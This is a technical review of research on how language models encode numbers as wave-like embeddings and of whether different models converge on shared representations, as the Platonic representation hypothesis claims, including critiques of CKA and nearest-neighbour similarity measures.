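A probe can test whether the waves identify individual numbers. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, faced the difficulty that a model has only one embedding for 42. A probe trained on that embedding could simply memorise it, so it has to learn a rule from other numbers and apply it to 42. Their sinusoidal probe gives each possible answer i the score

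score(i) = (W_out sᵢ) · (W_in x),

where x is the embedding and sᵢ is a fixed list of sines and cosines for the number i. The probe learns W_in, which compresses the embedding to 100 numbers, and W_out, which does the same for the waves. It answers with the number that has the highest score. Because the researchers can write down sᵢ for any number, the probe can name numbers it never saw in training.

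Kadlčík and colleagues divided the 1,000 numbers into 20 parts and tested the probe on each part in turn. The probe was nearly perfect in most models and more accurate than probes based on a straight line, a logarithmic scale or binary digits. Its accuracy fell to zero on random vectors and shuffled embeddings.

The clear exception was OLMo 2 32B. Its embeddings showed little regularity and the sinusoidal probe worked poorly on them, but the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. The smallest model in the family, OLMo 2 1B, had much more regular waves but got 22% and 28% wrong. Regular waves in the embeddings are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good arithmetic. OLMo 2 32B doesn't fit well with the idea that models converge as they improve, because it is the largest model in its family and one of the most accurate. Štefánik and colleagues left out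 models with more than 30 billion parameters because of hardware limits, so their finding of agreement doesn't cover OLMo 2 32B.

The waves seem to matter for addition in models that have them. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted those four embeddings until the probe could read them, the error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. A drop is what we would expect if the model uses the waves to add, but four numbers are too few for a firm conclusion.

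The sine-wave probes that Štefánik and colleagues trained on ordinary text, such as recipes and medical codes, were more than 90% accurate in most combinations of model and layer. The encoding of numbers also changed little from layer to layer. In three models, a probe trained on all layers except one intermediate layer could read numbers from that layer with 95–100% accuracy.

A version of the probe that learns its own frequencies also worked for the calendar. The researchers trained it on all but one day of the week, then tested whether it could identify the missing day, and did the same with months. In all six models, it identified six of the seven days and 11 of the 12 months. The one it missed was always the first in the list, even when the researchers reversed the order to start with Sunday or December, so the error probably comes from the probe and not from the models.

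These results show that each model has a wave-like code for numbers. But Štefánik and colleagues trained a new probe for every model, so the results don't show that a probe trained on Llama could decode numbers from Phi, even after a suitable change of coordinates.

### Spikes without separate classes

In 2026, Fu and colleagues argued that researchers had been conflating two kinds of agreement between models. Models show *spectral convergence* if their number embeddings have Fourier spikes at the same periods. They show *geometric convergence* if a linear probe can also sort the numbers into residue classes, which for a period of 10 means sorting them by last digit.

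Fu and colleagues measured the probe's success with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

which is 0% for guessing and 100% for perfect sorting, however many classes there are. For the last digit, a κ of 85% means that the probe gets about 87% of the numbers right.

They trained several kinds of system on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. One was a transformer with about 300 million parameters, and three were recurrent networks, which read text token by token and update a running memory. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recent designs whose memory follows a linear rule, while the LSTM, which dates from 1997, has a non-linear one. They also made classical word embeddings with word2vec and with a table of positive PMI values. Muon and AdamW are optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training.

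| System | κ for last digit, Muon | κ for last digit, AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| LSTM | – | near 0% |

The classical embeddings were in between, with 29.3% for word2vec and 27.1% for the PMI table.

All of these systems had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. So did a list of how often each number occurs in the text, presumably because round numbers are more common than their neighbours. The LSTM's spikes were more prominent than the transformer's, and its spectrum closely resembled that of the frequency list. Fu and colleagues conclude that the LSTM's embeddings record little about a number beyond how common it is. A number's frequency is not enough to find its last digit, since 37 and 53 may be about equally common.

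### How a number line can hide a spike

Fu and colleagues also prove that the strength of a wave doesn't determine whether the classes are separable. Some power at period T is necessary for any probe that relies on differences between the average embeddings of the classes. But no amount of power is sufficient, as they show by placing every number on a single line. Write each number as n = r + 10m, where r is the last digit, so that 37 has r = 7 and m = 3. Its position is

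e(n) = A·r + B·m.

The table compares a small and a large value of B, with A = 5.

| Number | Position with B = 0.03 | Position with B = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 35.09 | 185 |
| 47 | 35.12 | 235 |
| 937 | 37.79 | 4,685 |
| 38 | 40.09 | 190 |

With B = 0.03, numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 lie between 40 and 43, so nine cuts separate all ten last digits. With B = 50, the position is 5n, so the numbers form an ordinary number line and those ending in 7 are spread along its whole length. A linear probe with ten possible answers can divide a line into at most ten stretches, so it can classify at most 109 of the 1,000 numbers correctly by last digit, compared with 100 by guessing.

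The power at period 10 and its harmonics is exactly the same in both cases, because it depends only on how far apart the averages of the ten classes are. Every class contains the same values of m, so changing B moves all ten averages by the same amount. For example, numbers ending in 8 are always 5 further along, on average, than numbers ending in 7.

On this line, however, a large B also strengthens the other frequencies. At B = 50, the wave of period 10 no longer stands out from its neighbours in the spectrum. The construction therefore shows that power alone is a poor guide, but it would not mislead a researcher looking for peaks. The LSTM is more worrying because it has prominent peaks and still fails the probe. This can happen because a peak reflects averages over about 100 numbers for each last digit, while the probe has to sort individual numbers. The averages can differ clearly even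 if the individual numbers overlap.

Real embeddings have many dimensions, and the classes are easiest to separate if their averages differ in directions where the numbers within each class vary little. The Fourier spectrum adds up the power over all dimensions, so it discards this information. In the LSTM, variation within classes was 8,569 times as large in the most variable direction as in the least variable. Adding residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output as in a transformer, reduced this ratio to 1,048 and raised κ from about zero to 39% for the last digit and 85% for odd and even. Reducing the LSTM from twelve layers to four made no difference. The failure therefore seems to come from the design of this LSTM rather than its size or recurrence in general.

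### What the text has to supply

To find out where the separable classes come from, Fu and colleagues changed what the transformer could learn from its training text. In one experiment, they replaced the numbers in each text with a sequence of numbers from other texts. This preserved the typical order of numbers but broke their connection with the surrounding words. In other experiments, they shortened the context or limited how many numbers could interact with one another.

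| Condition | κ for last digit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, context of 1,024 tokens | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77.2% |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most two numbers can interact | 53.0% |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Context of 4 tokens | 47.4% |
| No numbers can interact | 45.0% |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8% |

The spikes remained after all of these changes, even when the researchers independently replaced each number with a random one, keeping only each number's overall frequency. However, the model trained on this data showed no geometric convergence.

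The transformer evidently learns last digits from several sources. With no interaction between numbers, it could still use the words around each number, and κ was 45.0%. Swapping the numbers left it only their typical sequences to learn from, and κ was 28.8%. Neither source alone brought κ close to its value under ordinary training. Even a context of two tokens did better than training with swapped numbers, so much of the information must be in the word or symbol just before the number.

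The optimiser also matters. Compared with AdamW, Muon improved κ by 13 percentage points for the transformer and 8 for Gated DeltaNet, but Mamba-2 did slightly better with AdamW. Two networks trained on the same text can therefore learn the same spectrum but differ in how easily a probe can separate the residue classes.

Fu and colleagues give some evidence that this difference affects what a model can do. They trained two of the transformers further on sums of six-digit and nine-digit numbers, and the one originally trained normally learned much faster than the one that had seen random numbers. But training with random numbers also prevents a model from learning anything else about quantities from text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separable classes.

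### Addition with and without wrapping

Models can also develop the same spikes and classes without training on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights only on addition, with numbers of up to nine digits split into three-digit tokens. Both optimisers produced spikes at the expected periods and almost perfect κ for 2, 5 and 10.

This happens because of how the numbers are split into tokens. In 456,789 + 123,456 = 580,245, the last tokens of the two numbers, 789 and 456, add up to 1,245, but the last token of the answer is 245 because the thousand carries over. The model therefore has to learn addition that wraps around at 1,000. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 suit this task because each period divides 1,000 evenly.

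When the researchers limited sums to 999, every number was a single token and no sum wrapped around. The periods of the spikes then depended on the optimiser and the random starting weights, and κ stayed near zero. One of the two AdamW runs still suddenly learned to solve new sums, though the other never did. A network can therefore learn addition without the representation that the nine-digit networks shared. This result may also explain why Zhou and colleagues' network, trained from random weights on small sums, did not develop the usual waves.

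Changing only the tokeniser had a similar effect. On sums of six-digit numbers, a tokeniser with three-digit tokens led to the usual spikes and separable classes, but one that gave most six-digit numbers a single token led to neither. The periods also depend on how people write numbers, since training in base 15 gave separable classes for periods 3, 5 and 15 instead.

Models that tokenise numbers differently can still represent them similarly in some respects, at least in the hidden layers. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) examined how activations change between 9 and 10, where numbers gain a digit. Llama 3 has one token for 10, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 use two, and Mistral and Phi 3.5 use three, counting the marker for a space. All of them had a comparable distortion in the spacing at that boundary, so the change in the number's written form seems to be enough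 to produce it.

### Where larger models differ

Fu and colleagues applied their linear probe to the number embeddings of eight existing models. The table gives κ for six of them. A negative value means the probe did slightly worse than guessing.

| Model | mod 2 | mod 3 | mod 7 | mod 9 | mod 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 99.4% | −3.5% | −9.4% | −6.9% | 99.9% |
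| Mamba (2.8 billion) | 99.8% | 99.4% | 5.7% | 30.6% | 99.9% |
| Llama 3.2 (3.2 billion) | 100% | 73.7% | −10.1% | −1.1% | 99.9% |
| Falcon-Mamba (7 billion) | 100% | 48.5% | −8.1% | 3.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 100% | 99.8% | −10.2% | 10.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) | 100% | 98.8% | 84.4% | 92.0% | 99.9% |

The last digit is almost perfectly readable in all the models, including GPT-2 from 2019, so there is hardly any room for further convergence on it. The models differ most on remainders that the last digit doesn't determine. For example, 12 and 22 both end in 2, but only 12 is divisible by 3. Mamba and Llama 3.2 are similar in size but differ by 26 percentage points on remainders after division by 3, and the much larger Falcon-Mamba does worse than both.

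DeepSeek-V3 is the only model in the table in which remainders after division by 7 are easy to read. This might be an early sign of a richer representation that other models would also develop at larger sizes, but DeepSeek-V3 is the only model of its size in the table, and it also differs from the others in training data and architecture. Testing the idea would require several very large models from different developers.

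### Which evidence of agreement survives

Of the three measures that Štefánik and colleagues used, these results most affect the overlap in frequencies. It measures spectral convergence, and Fu and colleagues showed that the main spikes appear even in raw counts of numbers. This doesn't explain the whole overlap, because the waves that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers account for only five of the 63 frequencies. A direct check would be whether the 63 strongest frequencies in the raw counts also match the models' frequencies. If they did, the perfect score would be evidence only that the models had read texts in which the same numbers are common.

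The RSA scores are stronger evidence because they depend on the similarity of every pair of numbers, including how strong each wave is. Two models with the same spikes can still get a low score. But a high score might partly reflect how common each number is, if all the models place common numbers near one another. The random word pieces partly control for this because they also vary in how common they are. A high score also doesn't show that the residue classes are separable, since two models with plain number lines would agree perfectly.

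Fu and colleagues' results don't undermine the sinusoidal probe. To identify a number it has never seen, the probe has to tell 37 from both 38 and 47, which it couldn't do if the embedding recorded only how common the number is. Exact identification doesn't prove that the last digits are linearly separable, because a linear probe with 1,000 possible answers could in principle read every number from a plain number line, even though a probe with ten answers couldn't read the last digits from it. But Kadlčík and colleagues found that a straight-line probe did worse than the sinusoidal one, so the embeddings are not plain number lines. For the Llama 3 family, the probes in the table above also confirm separability directly.

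There is therefore good evidence that several families of models have readable, wave-like number embeddings. The evidence that they have the *same* embeddings is weaker and consists mainly of the RSA scores.

### The same relations in different directions

Embeddings represent numbers without any context. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) investigated what stays constant when the context changes. They studied the numbers from 1 to 9 in BERT, an early Google model that predicts missing words, and in GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math. Each number appeared as a digit and as a word in sentences about quantities, comparisons, arithmetic, order and properties such as being odd or prime. They saved the activations from about three-quarters of the way through the layers.

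They compared tasks with Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rotates and uniformly rescales one set of points to fit another as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch. The average mismatch between tasks was about 0.010, and it rose to between 0.077 and 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers. The shuffled comparison is needed because nine points all the same distance apart would fit perfectly in any order. The relations between the numbers therefore stay largely the same across tasks.

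The directions that hold these relations change from task to task. In Qwen2.5-Math, the main directions for one task usually captured less than 20% of the variation in another. The overlap was larger for closely related tasks, reaching 36–42% for the number before and the number after. But when Hu and colleagues allowed any linear mapping between tasks, using SVCCA, the correlations were typically 0.80–0.90. This is weaker evidence than the Procrustes result, because such mappings can also stretch or compress the points, and the researchers report no shuffled baseline for them. They suggest that separate directions prevent tasks from interfering with each other while preserving the relations between numbers.

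Hu and colleagues also conclude that very different models share a consistent set of relations. Their Procrustes analysis doesn't establish this, because it compares tasks within each model and never fits BERT's numbers to Qwen's. The evidence across models is simpler. In both BERT and Qwen2.5-Math, activations become less similar as the difference or the ratio between two numbers grows. This agreement is modest, because any smooth, ordered line would produce much the same pattern. The models differed on a subtler pattern, in which small neighbours such as 1 and 2 are less similar than large neighbours such as 8 and 9. BERT had this pattern in every task where the researchers tested for it, while Qwen2.5-Math had it only in some, such as "greater than" but not "smaller than".

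BERT also represented digits and number words, such as "3" and "three", in different regions of its activation space, which Hu and colleagues describe as contrary to the Platonic representation hypothesis. However, the digits and the words had similar layouts, and in Qwen2.5-Math a single direction separated odd from even numbers in both formats. These similarities support the hypothesis if it requires only that the relations among the numbers match, and the separate regions count against it only if it also requires "3" and "three" to have the same position.

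## What does the Platonic representation hypothesis claim?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claims that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they have different training objectives and learn from different kinds of data, such as text and images. This model represents how likely events in the world are, separately and together. Whether BERT's separate regions for "3" and "three" count against the hypothesis depends on what "shared representation" means in the hypothesis.

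The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects outside. Here the prisoners are the models, the shadows are the training data, and the objects outside are the world that produces the data. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) traces the idea to early 2023, when Huh and three colleagues at MIT began discussing how making models larger affects their internal representations.

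### A table of similarities

In the paper's definition, a representation is a function f that gives each input a list of numbers. What matters is not the numbers themselves but the similarities between inputs, which form a table called a kernel:

K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ).

Two models have the same representation if their kernels are the same. If a text model and an image model have the same kernel, the words "apple" and "orange" are about as similar in the text model as photographs of an apple and an orange are in the image model, as Huh and colleagues explain in a summary of their work. The two models don't need the same number of dimensions, and rotating all of a model's vectors leaves its kernel unchanged.

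This definition requires only the similarities within each region to match, so BERT's separate regions aren't evidence against the hypothesis. It also partly answers Yao and colleagues' objection that the hypothesis doesn't specify what counts as the same representation. Representations with equal kernels can differ by a rotation or reflection but not by stretching, so a circle and an ellipse would count as different. The experiments, however, use a much looser standard than equality.

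### Three claims in one

The hypothesis claims that different models represent inputs in similar ways, that their representations become more similar as the models become more capable, and that the representation they are approaching reflects reality.

Each claim could be true without the next. Models could agree because they learned from the same web pages, without becoming more alike as they improve. They could also become more alike only because better models capture the quirks of a shared dataset more fully. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues used the name "Anna Karenina scenario" for the possibility that all successful networks represent data alike, after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike. The Platonic hypothesis adds that the shared representation is a model of the world.

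For this reason, agreement between models trained on different datasets is better evidence than agreement between models trained on the same dataset, and agreement between text and image models is better still. The month rings and number waves that language models share support the first claim, but those models learned mostly from similar text.

### Two ways to compare the tables

Real kernels never match exactly, so researchers need a score for how close they are. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole tables. It subtracts each model's average vector from all its vectors, calculates the two kernels K̄ and L̄, and takes

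CKA = Σ K̄ᵢⱼL̄ᵢⱼ / √(Σ K̄ᵢⱼ² · Σ L̄ᵢⱼ²),

where the sums run over all pairs of inputs. The score is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score depends only on which inputs are close together in each model. For each input, the score is the number of other inputs that are among its k nearest in both models, divided by k. The final score is the average over all inputs.

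Suppose a vision model and a language model each place five things along a line, and k is 2.

| Item | Position, vision | Position, language | Nearest two, vision | Nearest two, language | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0 | 0 | dog, cat | cat, dog | 2 |
| Dog | 1 | 4 | wolf, cat | cat, tennis ball | 1 |
| Cat | 3 | 3 | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 2 |
| Tennis ball | 8 | 7 | lemon, cat | dog, cat | 1 |
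| Lemon | 9 | 12 | tennis ball, cat | tennis ball, dog | 1 |

The lists share 7 of 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.7. Random lists would score 0.5 on average, because each item has only four possible neighbours, so 0.7 is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks. CKA for the same positions is 0.83. Almost two-thirds of the sum in its numerator comes from the wolf and the lemon, which are at opposite ends in both models. CKA is therefore sensitive to the overall layout, while the neighbour score depends only on the nearest few items.

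Huh and colleagues chose the neighbour score after CKA had shown only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. They argue that CKA is too strict, since it may not matter exactly how similar an orange and Bill Gates are in a model's representation. Their argument is reasonable, but using the neighbour score also makes the hypothesis easier to support. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, object that neighbour overlap is a much weaker criterion than the full agreement the hypothesis claims.

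### Stronger models share more neighbours

The first of the original experiments compared 78 vision models. Seventeen were vision transformers of various sizes, and the rest were convolutional networks, an older design, most of them small and trained on different image collections. The researchers measured competence by training linear probes for 19 image-classification tasks and counting a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best score any model achieved on it. They then calculated neighbour scores, with k = 10, on 1,000 photographs of places.

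Models that solved many tasks had similar neighbours, while weak models differed more from one another. Some of the convolutional networks learned only from synthetic images, so the weaker models may have differed more partly because their training data had less in common.

The main experiment compared language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with vision models, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The language models received the captions and the vision models received the pictures, so the researchers could compare each picture's neighbours with its caption's neighbours. They averaged the language models' activations over all the tokens in a caption, because the last token alone gave no strong signal. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

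The better a language model predicted web text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Stronger vision models also matched the language models better. The highest scores came from CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, and they fell when CLIP had extra training to classify images. Language models that matched the vision model DINOv2 more closely also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. The hypothesis predicts this, but it would also happen if larger models improved at everything.

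The scores were low, reaching only about 0.16 out of 1. At that score, a picture and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 for unrelated models. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between the scores and 1 is noise or a real difference between the models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that searching more layers raises the maximum score even for unrelated models, so part of the score may be an artefact.

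### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. The first is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. A model that only has to tell cats from dogs can rely on the shape of the ears, but a model that also has to describe photographs and judge distances has fewer options. Predicting text amounts to many tasks at once, and every additional training example adds a constraint. In a small example from Fu and colleagues, different addition networks used waves with the same periods for nine-digit numbers but not for sums below 1,000.

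The second cause is model size. If a task has one best representation, a small model may be unable to express it, and two small models may settle on different approximations. Larger models can express more functions, so they are more likely to find the best representation.

The third proposed cause of convergence is a bias towards simple solutions. A larger model has more ways to fit the same data, so size alone could also make models' representations less alike. But deep networks tend to find simple fits even without a penalty on large weights, and the paper suggests that this bias grows with size.

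The experiments don't separate these causes, since the stronger models also tend to be larger and trained on more data. The irregular number embeddings of OLMo 2 32B are a counterexample to a simple version of the argument from size.

### Limits the authors acknowledge

The most serious limit on the hypothesis is that different kinds of data contain different information. The word "apple" doesn't indicate whether the apple is red or green, and no photograph can easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the models' capacity and the information shared by their inputs limit how closely their representations can agree.

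They tested this by having Llama 3 8B shorten detailed image descriptions to different lengths. Longer descriptions gave higher neighbour scores, so some of the gap probably comes from what short captions leave out. The weaker version is more plausible but harder to refute, because missing information can explain a low score. Alexei Efros, a computer-vision researcher at Berkeley who has advised three of the paper's four authors, raised a related objection in Quanta Magazine. He argued that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain similar information by design, while much of what we encounter in the world is hard to translate from one medium to another.

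The paper lists several other limits:

- Fields such as robotics don't yet show the same convergence, partly because collecting data with robots is slow and expensive.
- Specialised systems may do better with shortcuts than with a general model of reality. A program that predicts protein structures may have little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane.
- Researchers may cause some of the agreement themselves, by favouring human-like systems and designs that run well on existing hardware.
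- There is no consensus on how to measure agreement.

The point about researchers' choices matters most for the claim about reality. If models have similar representations because laboratories copy one another's designs, we can learn little about the world from that similarity.

### Translating embeddings without matching examples

If two models arrange the same texts in nearly the same way, we should be able to match their embeddings by the arrangement alone. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tested this on models that turn whole passages into vectors. For each pair of models, they embedded a million short passages with one model and a million different passages with the other.

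Vec2vec trains networks to map embeddings from two models into a common space and out again. It trains a second set of networks to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and trains the translator to produce embeddings that those networks classify as real. Three further requirements preserve meaning. Mapping an embedding into the common space and back to its own model should return the original, as should translating it to the other model and back. Embeddings that were similar before translation should stay similar.

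The researchers then translated embeddings of new passages and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 real embeddings belonged to the same passage. Between models built on different base networks, it did in 82–100% of cases, compared with almost none without translation. The translated and real embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.74 to 0.87. The highest similarity in the main test, 0.92, is less informative because it comes from two models built on BERT, whose embeddings already matched perfectly without translation.

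The translators also worked well on tweets, although they were trained only on Wikipedia text and search queries. Between models with different base networks, accuracy at picking the right tweet out of 800 was at least 80% in all but one case. Accuracy was much lower for medical records (1% to 60% between such models) and for translations to and from CLIP (0% to 72%). Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

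This is strong evidence that text-embedding models share a detailed structure, because the translator had no matching examples to learn from. The result doesn't show that their kernels are equal, since the translator is a non-linear network that can distort one arrangement to fit another. The study also didn't test whether stronger models are easier to translate between, so it supports the claim that models agree but not the claims about capability or reality.

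### Comparisons with the brain

If models are converging on a representation of reality and the brain has one too, better models should also resemble the brain more closely. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) checked this against 25 brain-imaging studies published since 2023. In most of them, people read, listened or watched while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The researchers gave a model the same material and fitted a linear map that predicts the recordings from the model's activations. A more accurate prediction counts as closer alignment.

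The review looked at whether model size, variety of tasks and variety of data affect how well models predict brain activity. In one study, predictions improved with the logarithm of model size. In another, training models to follow instructions improved alignment by 6% on average, but a third study found no significant benefit after controlling for size. The results were more consistent for models trained on several kinds of data, such as text with images or video with sound. These models usually predicted brain activity better than models trained on one kind.

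Larger models may appear better aligned partly because their activations are longer, which gives a linear map more numbers to work with. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the larger models' advantage shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words were almost as well aligned as models trained on billions. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the studies generally support the hypothesis, though not uniformly.

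Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Brain*, compared 14 models trained on brain activity recorded with electrodes on the scalp (EEG). The test recordings came from six people watching the same television series. Within each family, models that retained more information about basic properties of the signal, such as the strength of its frequency bands, agreed more with models from other families on both CKA and the neighbour score. Model size had no consistent effect. The models that retained more of this information also agreed more with language models on CKA, but not consistently on the neighbour score. The hypothesis predicts the agreement among the EEG models, but models that retain the same basic properties would be expected to have more in common anyway.

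### Predicting simulated worlds

A world model predicts what happens next in an environment after a given action. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked whether such models become more alike when they learn to predict the same environment from different visual inputs. They trained identical six-layer predictors on top of different fixed vision models, in five simulated tasks such as navigating a maze or moving a rope. For each task, they measured how closely a predictor's neighbours matched those of a reference predictor that used a small version of DINOv2.

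During the first ten rounds of training, predictors based on two other vision transformers, SigLIP and MAE, became more similar to the reference in most tasks. A predictor based on a convolutional network, ResNet, remained very different from it. The vision models were already somewhat similar, but the predictors usually lost much of this similarity after one round and often regained some of it by the tenth. Learning to predict the environment therefore seems to have produced part of the agreement. Longer training didn't raise the scores steadily.

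The researchers also stitched predictors together, joining the first three layers of one to the last three of another and training only small adapter networks to connect them. A combination of DINOv2 and SigLIP solved 90% of the maze problems and 62% of the problems in a harder task with a wall, compared with at least 86% for either original model. With MAE's layers first, the stitched models solved more than 70% of the mazes but almost none of the wall problems.

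These results suggest that a shared task can make models more alike, as the first proposed cause predicts. But the predictors had the same design and training objective, and the world they shared was a simple simulator. The convolutional network's failure to converge also suggests that the choice of vision model still matters.

### A proof under ideal conditions

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, offer a mathematical argument for convergence. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to give related inputs, such as two captions of one scene, similar embeddings while keeping the embeddings spread out overall. Under their theorem, a text model and an image model trained separately learn the same embedding, up to a rotation, if their training pairs link the same states of the world equally often and the best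 solution is unique apart from rotation.

The theorem assumes perfect training and that every caption or picture identifies one state of the world. Balestriero and LeCun also tested the idea using text that accompanies 940 million web images. On the original Wikipedia test, a text model with 109 million parameters had a neighbour score of 0.184 with DINOv2, while Qwen2.5-72B, which is about 660 times larger, scored 0.154. A model trained to predict the next word on the same text scored only 0.111, so the choice of training pairs can matter more than size. Even at the best score, more than 80% of the neighbours were not shared.

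The uniqueness condition fails if both items in every pair show exactly the same state. Training then gives the model no reason to place similar scenes near each other, and any spread-out enough arrangement is equally good. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) raises this objection to one such proof. In real data, a caption such as "a dog on a beach" fits many scenes and so links them indirectly, but the theorem requires a caption to identify a single state.

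## Does the convergence survive stricter measurement?

Huh and colleagues found that larger language models shared more neighbours with vision models. But larger models also have longer activation vectors and more layers, and either difference can raise the similarity score between representations that have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues worked out the size of both effects, then measured the trend again without them.

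### Width: why unrelated models score above zero

CKA compares two tables of similarities, one from each model. Suppose each model's activations for n inputs are d-dimensional vectors of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. An input's similarity to itself is then about d, because it is a sum of d squares. Its similarity to any other input averages zero, with a typical size of √d. Both tables therefore always have large numbers on the diagonal.

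In the numerator of CKA, the diagonal contributes about nd², while the other products cancel on average. In the denominator, the diagonal again contributes nd², and the roughly n² other entries contribute d each. This gives

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d).

Two unrelated models therefore score 0.5 if there are as many dimensions as inputs, and 0.8 if there are four times as many dimensions as inputs. The original comparison used 1,024 captioned pictures, and the ratio of dimensions to inputs, d/n, ranged from 0.19 to 8. Random data would score 0.16 at the lowest ratio and 0.89 at the highest.

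Real activations have lower chance levels because they don't vary equally in all directions. Shi and colleagues give the exact average score after random re-pairing of the inputs:

chance CKA = √(P_A · P_B) / (n − 1),

where P is each model's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions that account for most of the variation. If two models have 4,096 dimensions but vary mainly along 20 of them, their chance level with 1,024 inputs is only 0.02.

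Width also inflates the score of models that really are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, however low the true value is. In random data with a true CKA of 0.25 and four times as many dimensions as inputs, the measured value would be about 0.85.

The neighbour score is much less affected. Whatever their width, two unrelated models share on average k/(n − 1) of their k nearest neighbours among n inputs. For ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, that is about 1%.

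### Depth: the best of many comparisons

Huh and colleagues reported the best score among all pairs of layers. A pair of 12-layer models gives 144 comparisons, while a pair with 80 and 40 layers gives 3,200. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 3,200 about 3.6. Neighbouring layers resemble one another, so the real difference is smaller, but deeper models still have an advantage. They also tend to be wider, so the two effects reinforce each other.

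### Null calibration

Gröger and colleagues correct both effects by measuring what the same procedure gives when the inputs no longer match:

1. Calculate the score as usual, including the search for the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random one, using the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Repeat the whole calculation on the shuffled pairs, including the search over layers.
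4. Do this several hundred times and sort all the scores, including the real one.
5. Take as the threshold τ the score that at most 5% of them exceed.
6. Replace the real score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with zero if s is below τ.

Shuffling leaves each model's activations, width and number of layers unchanged and breaks only the link between pictures and captions. Calibration keeps a perfect score at 1. Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, and a larger one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.13 to 0.09.

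On unrelated random data, the calibrated scores stayed at zero for all widths. For CKA, the method closely matched an existing formula that corrects for width, but it also works for other measures and for the search over layers.

### Neighbours keep the trend, global measures mostly lose it

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which make 204 pairs. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models.

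| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in width correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (mismatch after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour score, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour score, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

(The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs.) Calibration weakens the global trend to correlations of 0.39 and 0.45, which removes most of the evidence that global similarity grows as language models improve. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both CKA and the neighbour score. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), which attributes the agreement to linear structure, also says that the link with performance is limited to neighbour overlap.

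The results for videos and their descriptions were similar, but the neighbour score rose with language-model size only for the larger video models. Gröger and colleagues suggest that the smaller video models limited the agreement.

They also tested whether models agree on *how close* neighbours are, using a version of CKA with the similarity exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is close to zero unless two inputs are very near each other. With σ = 0.1, the raw scores were close to 1, but after calibration most pairs of models were no more similar than chance. This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems, because with such a small σ almost every input is similar only to itself, so both models' similarity tables are nearly all diagonal, with little else to compare. With σ = 0.5, the models agreed more than chance, although the agreement stopped growing for the largest models.

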